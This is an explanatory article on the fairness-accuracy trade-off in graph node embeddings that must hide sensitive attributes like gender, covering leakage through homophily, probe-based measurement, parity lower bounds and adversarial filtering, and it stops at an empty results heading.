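# The fairness-accuracy trade-off in node embeddings that must be independent of sensitive attributes

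## What a node embedding is and when it hides a sensitive attribute

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that link pairs of them. The nodes may be people and the edges friendships, or the nodes may be users and films and the edges ratings. A node embedding is a short vector of numbers that represents one node. Recommenders, classifiers and ranking programs use these vectors because a raw list of links is awkward to compute with. When the nodes are people, the vectors often reveal a sensitive attribute, meaning a property such as gender, age, race or political leaning that the embedding must not reveal. Researchers have tried to hide the attribute by building embeddings from which nobody can recover it. But the same numbers may also carry information needed for good recommendations, so hiding the attribute can make the embedding less useful. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, a survey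 by Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023), therefore describes the goal as a balance between fairness and accuracy.

In an invented example, four women (Ana, Bea, Carla and Dina) and four men (Emil, Finn, Georg and Hugo) use their school's social app. The women are all friends with one another, and so are the men. The only friendships between the two groups are Carla's with Finn and Dina's with Emil, so there are 14 friendships in total. The app stores the friendships but not anyone's gender.

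The app might use embeddings for two tasks. The first is link prediction, which estimates whether two nodes are, or will be, connected, so the app can suggest new friends. A common method multiplies the two nodes' vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. The second is node classification, which predicts a label for each node, such as whether a student will join the chess club.

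### How links carry the attribute into the embedding

Some embedding methods use random walks. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) adapts a technique for learning word vectors from text. It starts at a node, repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, and treats the resulting sequence of nodes as a sentence. It then adjusts the vector Φ(v) of each node v to minimise −log Pr(nodes within w steps of v in the walk | Φ(v)), so that a node's vector predicts its surroundings. Nodes with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. In the school network, the first step of a walk from Ana always reaches another woman, and the second step reaches a woman with probability 5/6. Ana's vector is therefore trained to predict mostly women, and Georg's to predict mostly men.

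A graph neural network (GNN) reaches a similar result by message passing, which repeatedly combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced a version that computes each layer as H′ = σ(ÂHW). Each row of H holds one node's current vector. Â is the matrix of links, with every node also linked to itself and each entry scaled down for nodes that have many links. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a non-linear function that typically sets negative numbers to zero. After one layer, a node's vector includes information from its neighbours, and after two, it also includes information from their neighbours.

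The leak appears even in a simplified version with no learned weights. Each of the eight students starts with a vector of eight entries, with a 1 in the student's own position and zeros elsewhere, so the input only identifies the student. Averaging each student's vector with those of the student's friends gives Ana 1/4 in each of the four women's positions, and Carla 1/5 in each of those positions and in Finn's. Suppose that only Ana and Georg state their gender on their profiles, and each other student is assigned the gender of whichever of the two gives the larger dot product. Carla's vector has a dot product of 0.20 with Ana's and 0.05 with Georg's, so she is assigned Ana's gender. This method assigns the right gender to all six students who did not state theirs.

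Deleting a gender column from the input would not have helped, because there was none. Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, call deleting the sensitive attribute a naive attempt at preventing discrimination, since other data usually depend on it. In their example, an embedding computed only from the links between US political blogs, with two numbers per blog, places liberal and conservative blogs in visibly separate clusters. Deleting every record of the attribute also prevents the developer from checking whether the embedding reveals it.

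This happens because of homophily, the tendency of nodes that share an attribute to be linked. Chen and colleagues measure it with the homophily ratio, the share of edges that join nodes with the same attribute value. In the school network, the ratio is 12/14, or 0.86, whereas only 12 of the 28 possible pairs (0.43) are of the same gender. Comparing the ratio with chance matters because in a network where nearly everyone belongs to one group, the ratio is high even if people choose friends at random. With two groups, a ratio of 0 would reveal a node's group as surely as a ratio of 1, because all of the node's neighbours would belong to the other group.

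*Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) found that all neighbours share one attribute value in roughly 90% of neighbourhoods in Cora, a citation network that researchers often use for tests. The figure is high partly because Cora has few links. It has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, about four links per paper, and a neighbourhood with a single neighbour automatically counts as uniform. Still, anyone who guesses a paper's attribute from its neighbours will usually be right.

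Message passing can also strengthen the pattern. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a toy network whose input features are spread evenly over both groups. Most links run within a group, so the output vectors still separate by group. According to *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the correlation with the sensitive attribute can grow from layer to layer, even when the input features exclude that attribute. Averaging over links can group nodes even without training. Kipf and Welling found that an untrained GNN with random weights arranges the 34 members of a karate club by community.

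### Independence, and what it guarantees

Let Z be the embedding of a randomly chosen node and S its sensitive attribute. Z is independent of S if it has the same distribution in every group, meaning that for any region B of the embedding space and any two groups a and b, P(Z in B | S = a) = P(Z in B | S = b). A classifier given the embedding then can't predict the attribute any better than one given only the group sizes.

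The mutual information between Z and S measures how much seeing Z reduces uncertainty about S, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. It is written I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z), where H measures uncertainty in bits. For two groups of equal size, H(S) is 1 bit. In the school network, the vector completely determines gender, so H(S | Z) is 0 and the mutual information is the full 1 bit.

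If every node in a finite network has a different vector, a lookup table from vectors to people recovers everyone's gender, no matter how the developer chose the vectors. The definition is therefore useful only for nodes drawn from a wider population, which is why tests of it use nodes that the classifier has not yet seen.

In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) arrived at zero mutual information by asking what a user would expect after pressing a button that tells a film service to ignore their gender. The user would naturally expect recommendations to no longer depend on gender. A service may score millions of user-film pairs, too many to correct one at a time. But if every score depends on the user only through the user's embedding, making the embedding independent of gender is enough.

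Suppose a predictor uses only Z, and let B be the set of vectors for which it predicts yes. The share of yes predictions in group a is P(Z in B | S = a), which by independence equals the share in group b. The predictor therefore satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal shares of positive predictions across groups. This holds for any predictor that uses only Z, including one written years later for a purpose the embedding's developer never considered. The guarantee also extends to link prediction. If the two nodes of a pair are drawn independently at random, the average score is the same for every combination of groups.

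The guarantee holds only if the predictor uses nothing but the embedding. Buyl and De Bie point out that their base method computes link probabilities from the embedding and separate background probabilities, so its predictions can be unfair even when its embeddings are independent of the attribute. Bose and Hamilton note that independence from each of several attributes does not imply independence from their combination. An embedding could reveal nothing about gender or age alone, yet reveal whether someone belongs to the group made up of young women and older men.

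But demographic parity for one predictor does not guarantee that the embedding hides the sensitive attribute. Suppose the school app invites every student with four friends to a debate. It can compute a student's number of friends by counting the non-zero entries in the student's vector and subtracting one. It invites Carla, Dina, Emil and Finn, who are half the women and half the men, so it satisfies demographic parity. A second developer could still infer the gender of all eight students from the same vectors and show a job advertisement to every man and no woman.

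### Measuring leakage

Nobody can check every possible classifier, so researchers train a new one, called a probe, to predict the sensitive attribute from the finished embeddings. They freeze the embeddings, train the probe on some of the nodes and test it on the rest. For their film data, Bose and Hamilton trained probes on 90% of users and tested them on the remaining 10%. The probe has to be new because some methods, including theirs, train the embedding against a classifier of the same kind, and the embedding may hide the attribute only from that classifier.

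For an attribute with two values, the usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation. A probe that ignores the embedding and gives everyone the same score gets 0.5, whatever the sizes of the groups. With accuracy, the baseline depends on those sizes. If 70% of users are men, a probe that always answers "man" is right 70% of the time without using the embedding.

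Studies often report accuracy-like scores for attributes with many values, and these scores must be compared with a majority guess. On untreated embeddings of film viewers, Bose and Hamilton's probe for age bracket scored 0.412, while always guessing the largest bracket scored 0.367. The embedding therefore added less than five points to what could be predicted from group sizes alone. Comparing the probe only with a random guess, which scored 0.141, would make the leakage look severe. For occupation, the probe scored 0.146, two points above the majority guess at 0.126.

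Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, tested random-walk embeddings of two real social networks with three kinds of probe. They measured each probe by its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. For gender among 4,039 Facebook accounts, the scores were between 0.57 and 0.61. For location among 7,624 users of the music service LastFM, with 18 possible locations, they reached 0.65 with DeepWalk and 0.83 with node2vec, a variant that steers the walks. The study doesn't report the score from always guessing the most common value. The LastFM scores suggest real leakage unless one location dominates the data, but the Facebook scores might be little better than that baseline.

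Buyl and De Bie combine the results for several groups into a representation bias score. For each group, the probe's AUC measures how well it tells members from everyone else, and the score is the average of these AUCs weighted by group size: RB = Σ (|Vₛ| / |V|) × AUCₛ, where |Vₛ| is the size of group s and |V| is the number of all nodes with the attribute. The ideal score is 0.5. Their text describes this weighting, but their printed formula divides each AUC by the group's size, and Chen and colleagues' survey repeats the division. The text must be right, because with groups of 900 and 100 people and a guessing probe, the printed formula would give about 0.006 instead of 0.5. A drawback of weighting by size is that the score barely rises when the probe identifies a small minority perfectly.

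### Measuring predictions and utility

The fairness of predictions needs separate measures. For node classification, the demographic parity gap is the largest difference in the rate of positive predictions between any two groups, max |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)|, where Ŷ is the prediction. For numerical predictions, such as income, the gap uses group averages instead of rates.

Two definitions are in use for pairs of nodes, and they can disagree. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) compares the average predicted link probability of same-group pairs with that of mixed pairs. Buyl and De Bie compute the average for each combination of groups separately and take the largest difference. Suppose an app that suggests friends has as many women as men, and its average predicted link probability is 0.6 for pairs of women, 0.2 for pairs of men and 0.4 for mixed pairs. Same-group pairs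 then average 0.4, the same as mixed pairs, so the first gap is zero. The second gap is 0.4, the difference between pairs of women and pairs of men.

Both definitions use scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Kariotakis and Konar explain that link predictors normally produce a ranking, from which a service shows the top few entries, so there is no natural threshold for separating yes from no. Because an average over all pairs can miss what happens in those top entries, Buyl and De Bie also report how often each combination of groups appears among the highest-scoring pairs. Bose and Hamilton take the absolute difference between groups in each film's average predicted rating before averaging over films. Otherwise, a system that predicts higher ratings from women for romances and lower ones for war films could appear even-handed because the differences would cancel out.

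Equal opportunity restricts the comparison to cases where the true answer is positive. For nodes, the gap is |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)|, where Y is the true label. For pairs, it compares the groups' average scores on links that exist. In the school network, a perfect link predictor gives probability 1 to all 12 same-gender pairs and to 2 of the 16 mixed pairs. Its equal opportunity gap is zero because it finds every true friendship, but its parity gap is 1 − 2/16, or 0.875. Buyl and De Bie note that in some applications such a predictor would not be considered discriminatory, because it reflects the ground truth. Achieving parity here requires prediction errors. Independence of the embedding implies parity, so it can reduce accuracy for the same reason.

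Utility is how well the embedding serves its intended task. For node classification, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of correct labels. For link prediction, it is again the AUC, here the chance that a linked pair of nodes scores higher than an unlinked pair. The AUC should be as close to 1 as possible for links, but 0.5 for the sensitive attribute. For ratings, researchers use the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. A lower RMSE is better, and large errors get extra weight because they are squared. For example, three predictions that miss by 0, 0 and 2 stars have an average error of 0.67 stars but an RMSE of 1.15.

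### Reading a trade-off curve

Most methods have a setting for how much weight they give to fairness. Bose and Hamilton's method minimises prediction error plus λ times a penalty for revealing the attribute. With λ = 0, it ignores fairness. As λ grows without limit, one available solution is to give every person the same vector, which hides everything but is useless for prediction. Training the model at several values of λ between these extremes gives points of utility against leakage, which form the trade-off curve. The curve can instead plot utility against the parity gap.

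Buyl and De Bie plot link prediction AUC on the vertical axis and representation bias on the horizontal axis, so the ideal is at the top left. A method whose point is higher and further left than another's is better on both measures. If its point is higher but further right, the two points don't show which method has the better trade-off, and the methods have to be compared at the same level of representation bias. Comparing each method with its own untreated version shows how much its fairness step lowers AUC. A gap in AUC between two different methods may have nothing to do with fairness. In Buyl and De Bie's experiments, for example, DeBayes used vectors of 8 numbers and the random-walk method used vectors of 128, and the underlying programs also differed.

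Leakage scores deserve more suspicion than utility scores. A link predictor with an AUC of 0.9 ranks links that well on the test data, whereas a probe with an AUC of 0.5 shows only that this particular probe failed to predict the sensitive attribute, possibly because it had too few examples, poor settings or too simple a form. For example, an embedding might be a single number, with half the women at −1, the other half at +1 and all the men at 0. A linear probe can only rank people by that number in increasing or decreasing order, and both orders give an AUC of exactly 0.5, but a probe that squares the number first can separate the women from the men perfectly.

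Bose and Hamilton gave their probe the same architecture and capacity as the classifier used in training, so both may miss the same information. Buyl and De Bie used two probes, a linear one (logistic regression) and a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, and tuned each separately for every method and attribute. On a network of computer scientists who had written papers together, their debiased embeddings made the linear probe worse at predicting each author's continent, but the support vector machine still separated the continents well. Measured leakage is therefore a lower bound, up to sampling noise, and a better probe can only move the point further from the ideal corner.

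## Why hiding an attribute can cost accuracy

Suppose a school has 100 women and 100 men, and 30 of the women and 60 of the men will join the chess club. If an embedding is independent of gender, any predictor that uses only the embedding must predict yes at the same rate for women and men. It therefore can't be right about all 200 students, because that would require predicting yes for 30 women and 60 men. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a general lower bound on this error. The bound depends on the base-rate gap, the difference between groups in how often the true label is positive, which is 0.3 here. It holds for every method, regardless of data or computing power.

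### The proof

Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates of the two groups, q₀ and q₁ the shares of each group that the predictor labels yes, and Err₀ and Err₁ the error rates.

Within a group, the error rate is at least the difference between q, the share of people predicted yes, and p, the share whose true answer is yes. If 60 of 100 men will join and the predictor picks 45, it misses at least 15 joiners, whichever 45 it picks. In general, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, |E[Ŷ] − E[Y]| ≤ E|Ŷ − Y| within each group. The left side is |q − p|, and the right side is the error rate, because |Ŷ − Y| is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

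Demographic parity requires q₀ and q₁ to equal the same number q. The distance from p₀ to p₁ can't exceed the distance from p₀ to q plus the distance from q to p₁, so

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + Err₁.

The two error rates therefore sum to at least the base-rate gap. They can't both be below half the gap, so in the chess club example at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more.

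Even a predictor that knew every true answer would face this limit. If it had to satisfy parity and otherwise made as few mistakes as possible, its error rates would be:

| Share predicted yes | Error rate, women | Error rate, men | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Any share between 0.3 and 0.6 reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can prove a higher bound from the base rates alone. The share chosen within that range determines which group bears the errors.

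The bound ignores group sizes, which affect overall accuracy. If women made up 90% of the students, a predictor could predict yes for 30% of each group and be wrong about only 3% of all students. All of the mistakes would be about men, 30% of whom would get the wrong prediction. Zhao and Gordon warn that the overall error can be small even when the error for a minority is large.

For a single yes-or-no task, hiding the attribute completely need not reduce accuracy more than requiring parity does, because the embedding could contain only the fair prediction. But developers usually want one embedding to serve several tasks, and the bound then applies to each task separately, using that task's base-rate gap.

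### When some information still leaks

Training rarely achieves exact independence. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*, measure what remains by the attacker's advantage, the largest difference between two groups in how often any classifier answers "group 1":

Adv = max over f of |P(f(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − P(f(Z) = 1 | S = 0)|.

The advantage is 0 when the embeddings are independent of the sensitive attribute and 1 when an attacker can recover it fully. It equals the total variation distance between the two groups' embedding distributions, which is the largest difference between the groups' probabilities of falling in the same region of the embedding space. This equality holds because every region defines a classifier that predicts group 1 for embeddings inside it and group 0 for those outside. With groups of equal size, an advantage of 0.1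 means that the best attacker guesses right 55% of the time. The AUC of the best possible probe is then between 0.55 and 0.595.

A predictor that uses the embedding is itself one of the classifiers an attacker could try, so its demographic parity gap can't exceed the attacker's advantage. The proof now needs a middle term for the difference between q₀ and q₁:

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + |q₀ − q₁| + Err₁, and therefore Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − Adv.

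In the chess club example, an advantage of 0.1 lowers the bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates from 0.3 to 0.2. The predictor could then pick 40% of the women and 50% of the men, with an error rate of 0.1 in each group. At an advantage of 0.3 or more, the bound no longer restricts the error. This is a lower bound on error, whereas Kariotakis and Konar's results for FairProp give an upper bound on the parity gap.

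Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on 1994 US census records, which contain no links between people. The task was to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did, a base-rate gap of 0.197. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network against a second network, which was trained to predict gender from the first network's last hidden layer, and gave the second network increasing weight. The lower bound in the table is the base-rate gap minus the measured parity gap.

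| Weight on hiding gender | Parity gap | Sum of error rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

The untreated network's errors were far above the bound because census answers don't fully determine income. Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the parity gap and added only 0.020 to the errors. Raising it to 50 added another 0.065 but barely changed the parity gap or the bound. The theorem doesn't explain the extra 0.065 in error, which more likely came from the training.

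### A version for GNN embeddings

Liao and colleagues proved a related bound while developing an adversarial training method for GNNs. Their bound uses the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that one group's embeddings would have to move to match the other group's distribution. W can differ sharply from the total variation distance. If every woman's embedding is the number 0 and every man's is 0.01, the total variation distance is 1, because the number reveals everyone's gender, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01.

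A small Wasserstein distance restricts only predictors that respond gradually to changes in the embedding. The theorem therefore assumes that the predictor has a Lipschitz constant C, meaning that moving an embedding by a distance d changes the prediction by at most C × d. It also assumes that all embeddings lie within a radius R of the origin. Then

ε₀ + ε₁ ≥ δ − C·W ≥ δ − 2RC·Adv,

where δ is the base-rate gap and ε₀ and ε₁ are the groups' average cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the true label.

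The proof uses the same triangle inequality. Cross-entropy is never smaller than the distance between the predicted probability and the true label, so it can replace the error rate. The groups' average predictions differ by at most C·W, which gives the first inequality. No two embeddings are more than 2R apart, so W is at most 2R·Adv, which gives the second. The paper writes out the proof for yes-or-no predictions, which rarely have a usable Lipschitz constant because they jump at a boundary, but the same steps work for probabilities.

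With C = 1, R = 1 and an advantage of 0.1, the last expression gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for the chess club, which is weaker than Zhao and Gordon's 0.2. The Wasserstein form is stronger for the embeddings at 0 and 0.01, where it gives 0.29 if C = 1, while Zhao and Gordon's bound is uninformative because the advantage is 1. But a predictor with C = 100 could separate 0 from 0.01 completely, and the Wasserstein bound would be negative. A developer who checks only the Wasserstein distance can't rule out that a later user will use such a steep predictor.

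Both theorems assume that the label and the attribute each have two values, although both papers describe the extension to attributes with more values as straightforward. Zhao and Gordon's bound does not require a Lipschitz constant or a radius. Liao and colleagues' proof does not rely on message passing, so it also applies to embeddings from random walks.

Liao and colleagues also show that any attacker who guesses the attribute from the embedding is wrong with probability at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)), where H is the uncertainty about the attribute, in bits, that remains after seeing the embedding. For two groups of equal size and a fully independent embedding, H is 1 and the formula gives 0.19, although the true minimum is 0.5. The bound is loose because it replaces an exact but awkward function with a simpler one. For attackers with Lipschitz constant C, a second lower bound is min(α, 1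 − α) × (1 − C·W), where α is the share of group 0. This gives the correct 0.5 when the groups are equal in size and W is 0.

The theorem's floors hold for the embedding that best solves the training problem, assuming that the predictor and the attacker can be any functions and that training minimises the loss over the whole population rather than a sample. Real training guarantees none of these conditions. The proof of the first floor needs only the embedding's value of H, but nobody can measure H directly from a trained embedding. A probe's cross-entropy gives only an upper bound on H, up to sampling noise, whereas the floor requires a lower bound.

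### From nodes to links

In link prediction, the predictions are about pairs of nodes instead of people, and the two groups are same-group pairs and mixed pairs. When same-group pairs connect more often, a predictor that is always right violates parity. In the network of eight students, it does so by 0.875, which is the base-rate gap. A predictor with the same average prediction for both kinds of pair must therefore have error rates on the two kinds that sum to at least 0.875. On average, it is wrong on at least 37.5% of all pairs.

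That part of the argument holds for any collection of pairs. But independent embeddings guarantee parity only if the two nodes in a pair are drawn independently, which is nearly true when pairs are drawn uniformly from a large network. For such pairs, a small leak of the sensitive attribute hardly weakens the bound. If the groups are equal in size and the attacker's advantage on single nodes is 0.1, the advantage in telling same-group pairs from mixed pairs is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the node-level difference contributes one factor for each node.

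Many test sets instead contain equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and the bound doesn't directly apply to them. Linked people often have similar embeddings, and most linked pairs share a gender. The same-gender pairs in these test sets can therefore have more similar embeddings than the mixed pairs, even if no single embedding reveals anything about gender. A predictor can use this similarity to give same-gender pairs higher scores.

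Requiring parity within a test set can force much higher error rates than requiring it over all pairs. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each have eight friends of their own gender and two of the other. About 0.8% of same-gender pairs and 0.2% of mixed pairs are then linked, so parity over all pairs requires the error rates for the two kinds of pair to sum to at least 0.006. A predictor can satisfy parity at that bound by identifying all 10,000 friendships and adding 6,000 false ones between women and men. A test set of 10,000 linked and 10,000 unlinked pairs would contain only about 30 of those false links, so the predictor would seem almost perfect. Within that test set, however, about 62% of same-gender pairs and 29% of mixed pairs are linked, so parity there would force the two error rates to sum to at least 0.33.

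*Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) confirms that parity between same-group and mixed pairs can hide disparities between subgroups. A reproducibility study, *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), reaches the same conclusion. Comparing finer categories can also reduce accuracy. If pairs of women connect more often than pairs of men, the bound applies to that gap too.

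### Limits of the bound

When the base rates match, the bound is zero, but hiding the attribute can still reduce accuracy. Suppose half the women and half the men will join the chess club. The data show exactly which women will join. For the men, the data show only that one sixth will not join and that each of the others will join with probability 0.6. The most accurate predictor predicts that half the women and five sixths of the men will join, and it is wrong about one third of the men. The most accurate way to achieve parity is to predict that only half the men will join, which raises the error rate for men to 0.4. The bound does not reflect this loss because it depends only on the base rates, not on how well the data predict the label in each group.

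Another objection is that the bound counts errors against recorded labels, which may be biased. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men were good enough for the chess team, but the coach turned away half of those 60 women. The recorded positive rates are then 0.3 for women and 0.6 for men. A predictor that picks all 60 good women has a measured error rate of 0.3 for women, although it judges everyone's ability correctly. Zhao and Gordon start from the concern that automated decisions might propagate bias in historical data, but their theorem treats the recorded labels as the truth. A drop in measured accuracy reflects real errors if the records are accurate, but may reflect better decisions if they are biased. Parity doesn't ensure better decisions, because a predictor could also reach 60 women by adding 30 who play badly to the 30 the coach accepted, and its measured accuracy would be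 the same.

The bound also depends on the choice of demographic parity. A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity, whatever the base rates. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, study equalized odds, which compares the groups among people with negative labels as well as those with positive labels. They match the distributions of the embeddings across groups within each label. Every predictor that uses only such embeddings satisfies equalized odds, and the lower bound on the sum of errors falls to zero.

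Under this condition, however, the embedding can reveal as much about the attribute as the label does. An embedding that consists only of the true label satisfies the condition, and in the original chess club example it gives an attacker an advantage of 0.3. The advantage can't exceed the base-rate gap, but a user who asked the service to hide their gender would still not get what they asked for. The developer also has to know the label in advance, so the method doesn't protect against unfairness in later tasks.

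### Equal error rates

Zhao and Gordon also proved a positive result. Applied to an embedding, it limits how far the groups' error rates can differ:

|Err₀ − Err₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + TV + D.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the errors of the best predictor for each group, and TV is the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings. D is how often the two groups' best predictors disagree, measured in whichever group gives the smaller value. Independence makes TV zero. If the embedding also determines the label exactly and the same predictor is best for both groups, every predictor has equal error rates in the two groups.

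These ideal conditions can't hold when base rates differ, because applying one rule to identical distributions gives both groups the same share of positive predictions. For an independent embedding, the remaining terms always sum to at least the base-rate gap. In the chess club example, the theorem therefore can't guarantee that the error rates differ by less than 0.3. In the census experiment, the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only slightly, from 0.115 without the second network to 0.106 at a weight of 5 and 0.112 at a weight of 50.

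### Estimating the best attainable curve

No method can have an error below the bound, but the data may not allow any method to reach it. A developer needs to know the lowest error the available data allow at each level of leakage or parity gap. Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that the best rules for yes-or-no decisions compare the probability that a person's true label is positive with a threshold set separately for each group. The resulting trade-off curve depends on the population, what the decision-maker values and the fairness measure, but not on whether a developer changes the data, the training or the final predictions.

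Comparing methods only with each other doesn't show how far they are from this curve. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimates two limits. The first assumes that the predictor knows the true label and the attribute, so no method can pass it. The second assumes only the available data. A method below the second limit could improve through better training, but passing that limit requires more data.

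One of their experiments uses FairFace, a collection of face photographs, with the person's sex as the label and race as the sensitive attribute. Of three existing methods, the best on both measures had an accuracy of 93.3% and a parity gap of 5.8%. The estimated limit was an accuracy of 94.4% with a parity gap of 3.1%. The best method's parity gap was therefore nearly twice the estimated limit, which could not have been learned by comparing only the three methods. The estimate may be too optimistic because the researchers calculated it from all the data, without a separate test set. However, their program is not guaranteed to find the optimum, so the true limit could also be better than the estimate.

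An earlier paper, *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021), obtained a near-optimal trade-off curve from an exact formula. Its method restricts the embedding to functions for which such a formula exists and assumes that low-dimensional projections of the data are roughly normally distributed.

*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) presents MIFPO, a method that plots the lowest prediction error against the total variation distance, which is the attacker's advantage, without training an embedding. MIFPO trains a classifier for each group to estimate every person's probability of a positive label, and sorts these probabilities into bins. It then calculates how an ideal embedding would merge the bins of one group with those of the other. This calculation is manageable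 because each point of an optimal embedding needs to represent at most one type of person from each group, as the paper proves. On three standard data sets, an existing method for learning fair embeddings had higher errors than the calculated optimum. MIFPO works only for labels with few possible values, and its solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the trade-off using only each person's group and the probability c that their label is positive. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate rule predicts yes when c is at least 1/2. For demographic parity, the thresholds become 1/2 + λ/(2π₁) for group 1 and 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) for group 0, where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population and λ sets the strength of the correction. A yes prediction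 is wrong with probability 1 − c and a no prediction with probability c, so averaging these probabilities over everyone gives the error rate. Repeating the calculation for different values of λ traces the trade-off curve.

In their experiments, this curve lay below the errors of the competing methods, except for MIFPO, which usually gave lower errors. They argue that MIFPO's curve varies too much between runs and isn't the true optimum, so comparing a method with it exaggerates the room for improvement. In theory, though, the two curves should coincide for a yes-or-no label, because a prediction can serve as the whole embedding, and no prediction made from an embedding can have a parity gap larger than the attacker's advantage. Since the curves differ, at least one of the estimates is probably inaccurate.

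Limited data also keep a developer from reaching the curve even when its position is known. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, calculate how large this shortfall can be and find that it affects the groups unequally. The estimates by Dehdashtian, Kozdoba, Sharma and their colleagues come from tables and images, where each person or picture is a separate example. In a network, the probability of a positive label can depend on a node's neighbours, so to estimate the curve for node embeddings, a developer would first need a graph model that estimates these probabilities accurately.

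## Adversarial training on film ratings and social data

Adversarial training pairs the embedding with a second model, the discriminator, which predicts the sensitive attribute from it. Training adjusts the embedding to make those predictions less accurate. In 2019, Bose and Hamilton used this approach to let users choose which attributes to hide, such as gender alone or both gender and age. Training a separate model for each choice soon becomes impractical, because ten attributes have 1,024 combinations.

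### One filter per attribute

The method works with any program that gives node u a vector ENC(u). For each attribute k there is a filter fₖ, a small neural network that turns this vector into another of the same length. To hide a set of attributes T, the service averages the outputs of their filters:

C-ENC(u, T) = (1/|T|) × Σ fₖ(ENC(u)), summed over the attributes k in T.

Averaging the filters' outputs does not by itself hide sensitive attributes. If the gender filter removed gender but kept age, and the age filter did the reverse, their average would still contain both. The average can also reveal an attribute that neither output reveals. Suppose the gender filter outputs +1 for a random half of the women and a random half of the men, and −1 for everyone else. The age filter outputs the same number as the gender filter for each woman and the opposite number for each man. Neither output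 depends on gender, but their average is +1 or −1 for every woman and 0 for every man.

Bose and Hamilton therefore train the discriminators on the averaged vector. At every training step, they include each attribute with probability 0.5 and compute the average for the resulting set. With three attributes, each combination comes up in about one in eight steps, so the filters learn to work in combination.

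The discriminator Dₖ gives a probability to each possible value of attribute k. For a link e between user u and another node, the loss is

L(e) = L_edge + λ × Σ log Dₖ(C-ENC(u, T), aₖ),

where L_edge is the ordinary link prediction loss and aₖ is the user's true value. (The printed formula sums over all possible values, but the method makes sense only if the true one counts.) The logarithm is close to zero when the discriminator is sure of the right answer and strongly negative when it gives that answer little chance. With λ = 1, pushing the probability of the right answer from 0.9 down to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.59.

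Training alternates between updating the embedding and filters to lower L(e), with the discriminators fixed, and updating the discriminators to raise L(e), with the embedding and filters fixed. Bose and Hamilton made five discriminator updates for every embedding update, because the discriminators gave too weak a signal with fewer. They set λ to 1,000 by default.

### What the theorem guarantees

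Bose and Hamilton show that the mutual information between the embedding and the attribute tends to zero as λ goes to infinity. They adapt a proof about generative adversarial networks, changing the discriminator's task from separating real and artificial data to predicting a two-valued attribute.

The reason is easiest to see with a perfect discriminator, which outputs the true probability of each attribute value given the embedding. Its average log probability for the right answer is −H(S | Z). Since H(S | Z) = H(S) − I(Z; S), the average loss becomes

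average L_edge + λ × I(Z; S) − λ × H(S).

The last term depends only on the group sizes, so training can't change it. Training therefore minimizes the link prediction loss plus λ times the information the embeddings carry about the attribute. When λ is large enough, even a slight leak increases this sum more than any improvement in link prediction can reduce it.

The theorem assumes that both networks have enough capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum each time the embedding changes. Five updates don't guarantee that optimum. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful embedding, because a constant vector for everyone has zero mutual information too. But an embedding that keeps only the part of a user's taste in films that is unrelated to gender has the same zero penalty and predicts ratings better, so its total loss is lower. If such information exists and training still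 produces a constant vector, the training has failed to find the best solution.

### Results on film ratings

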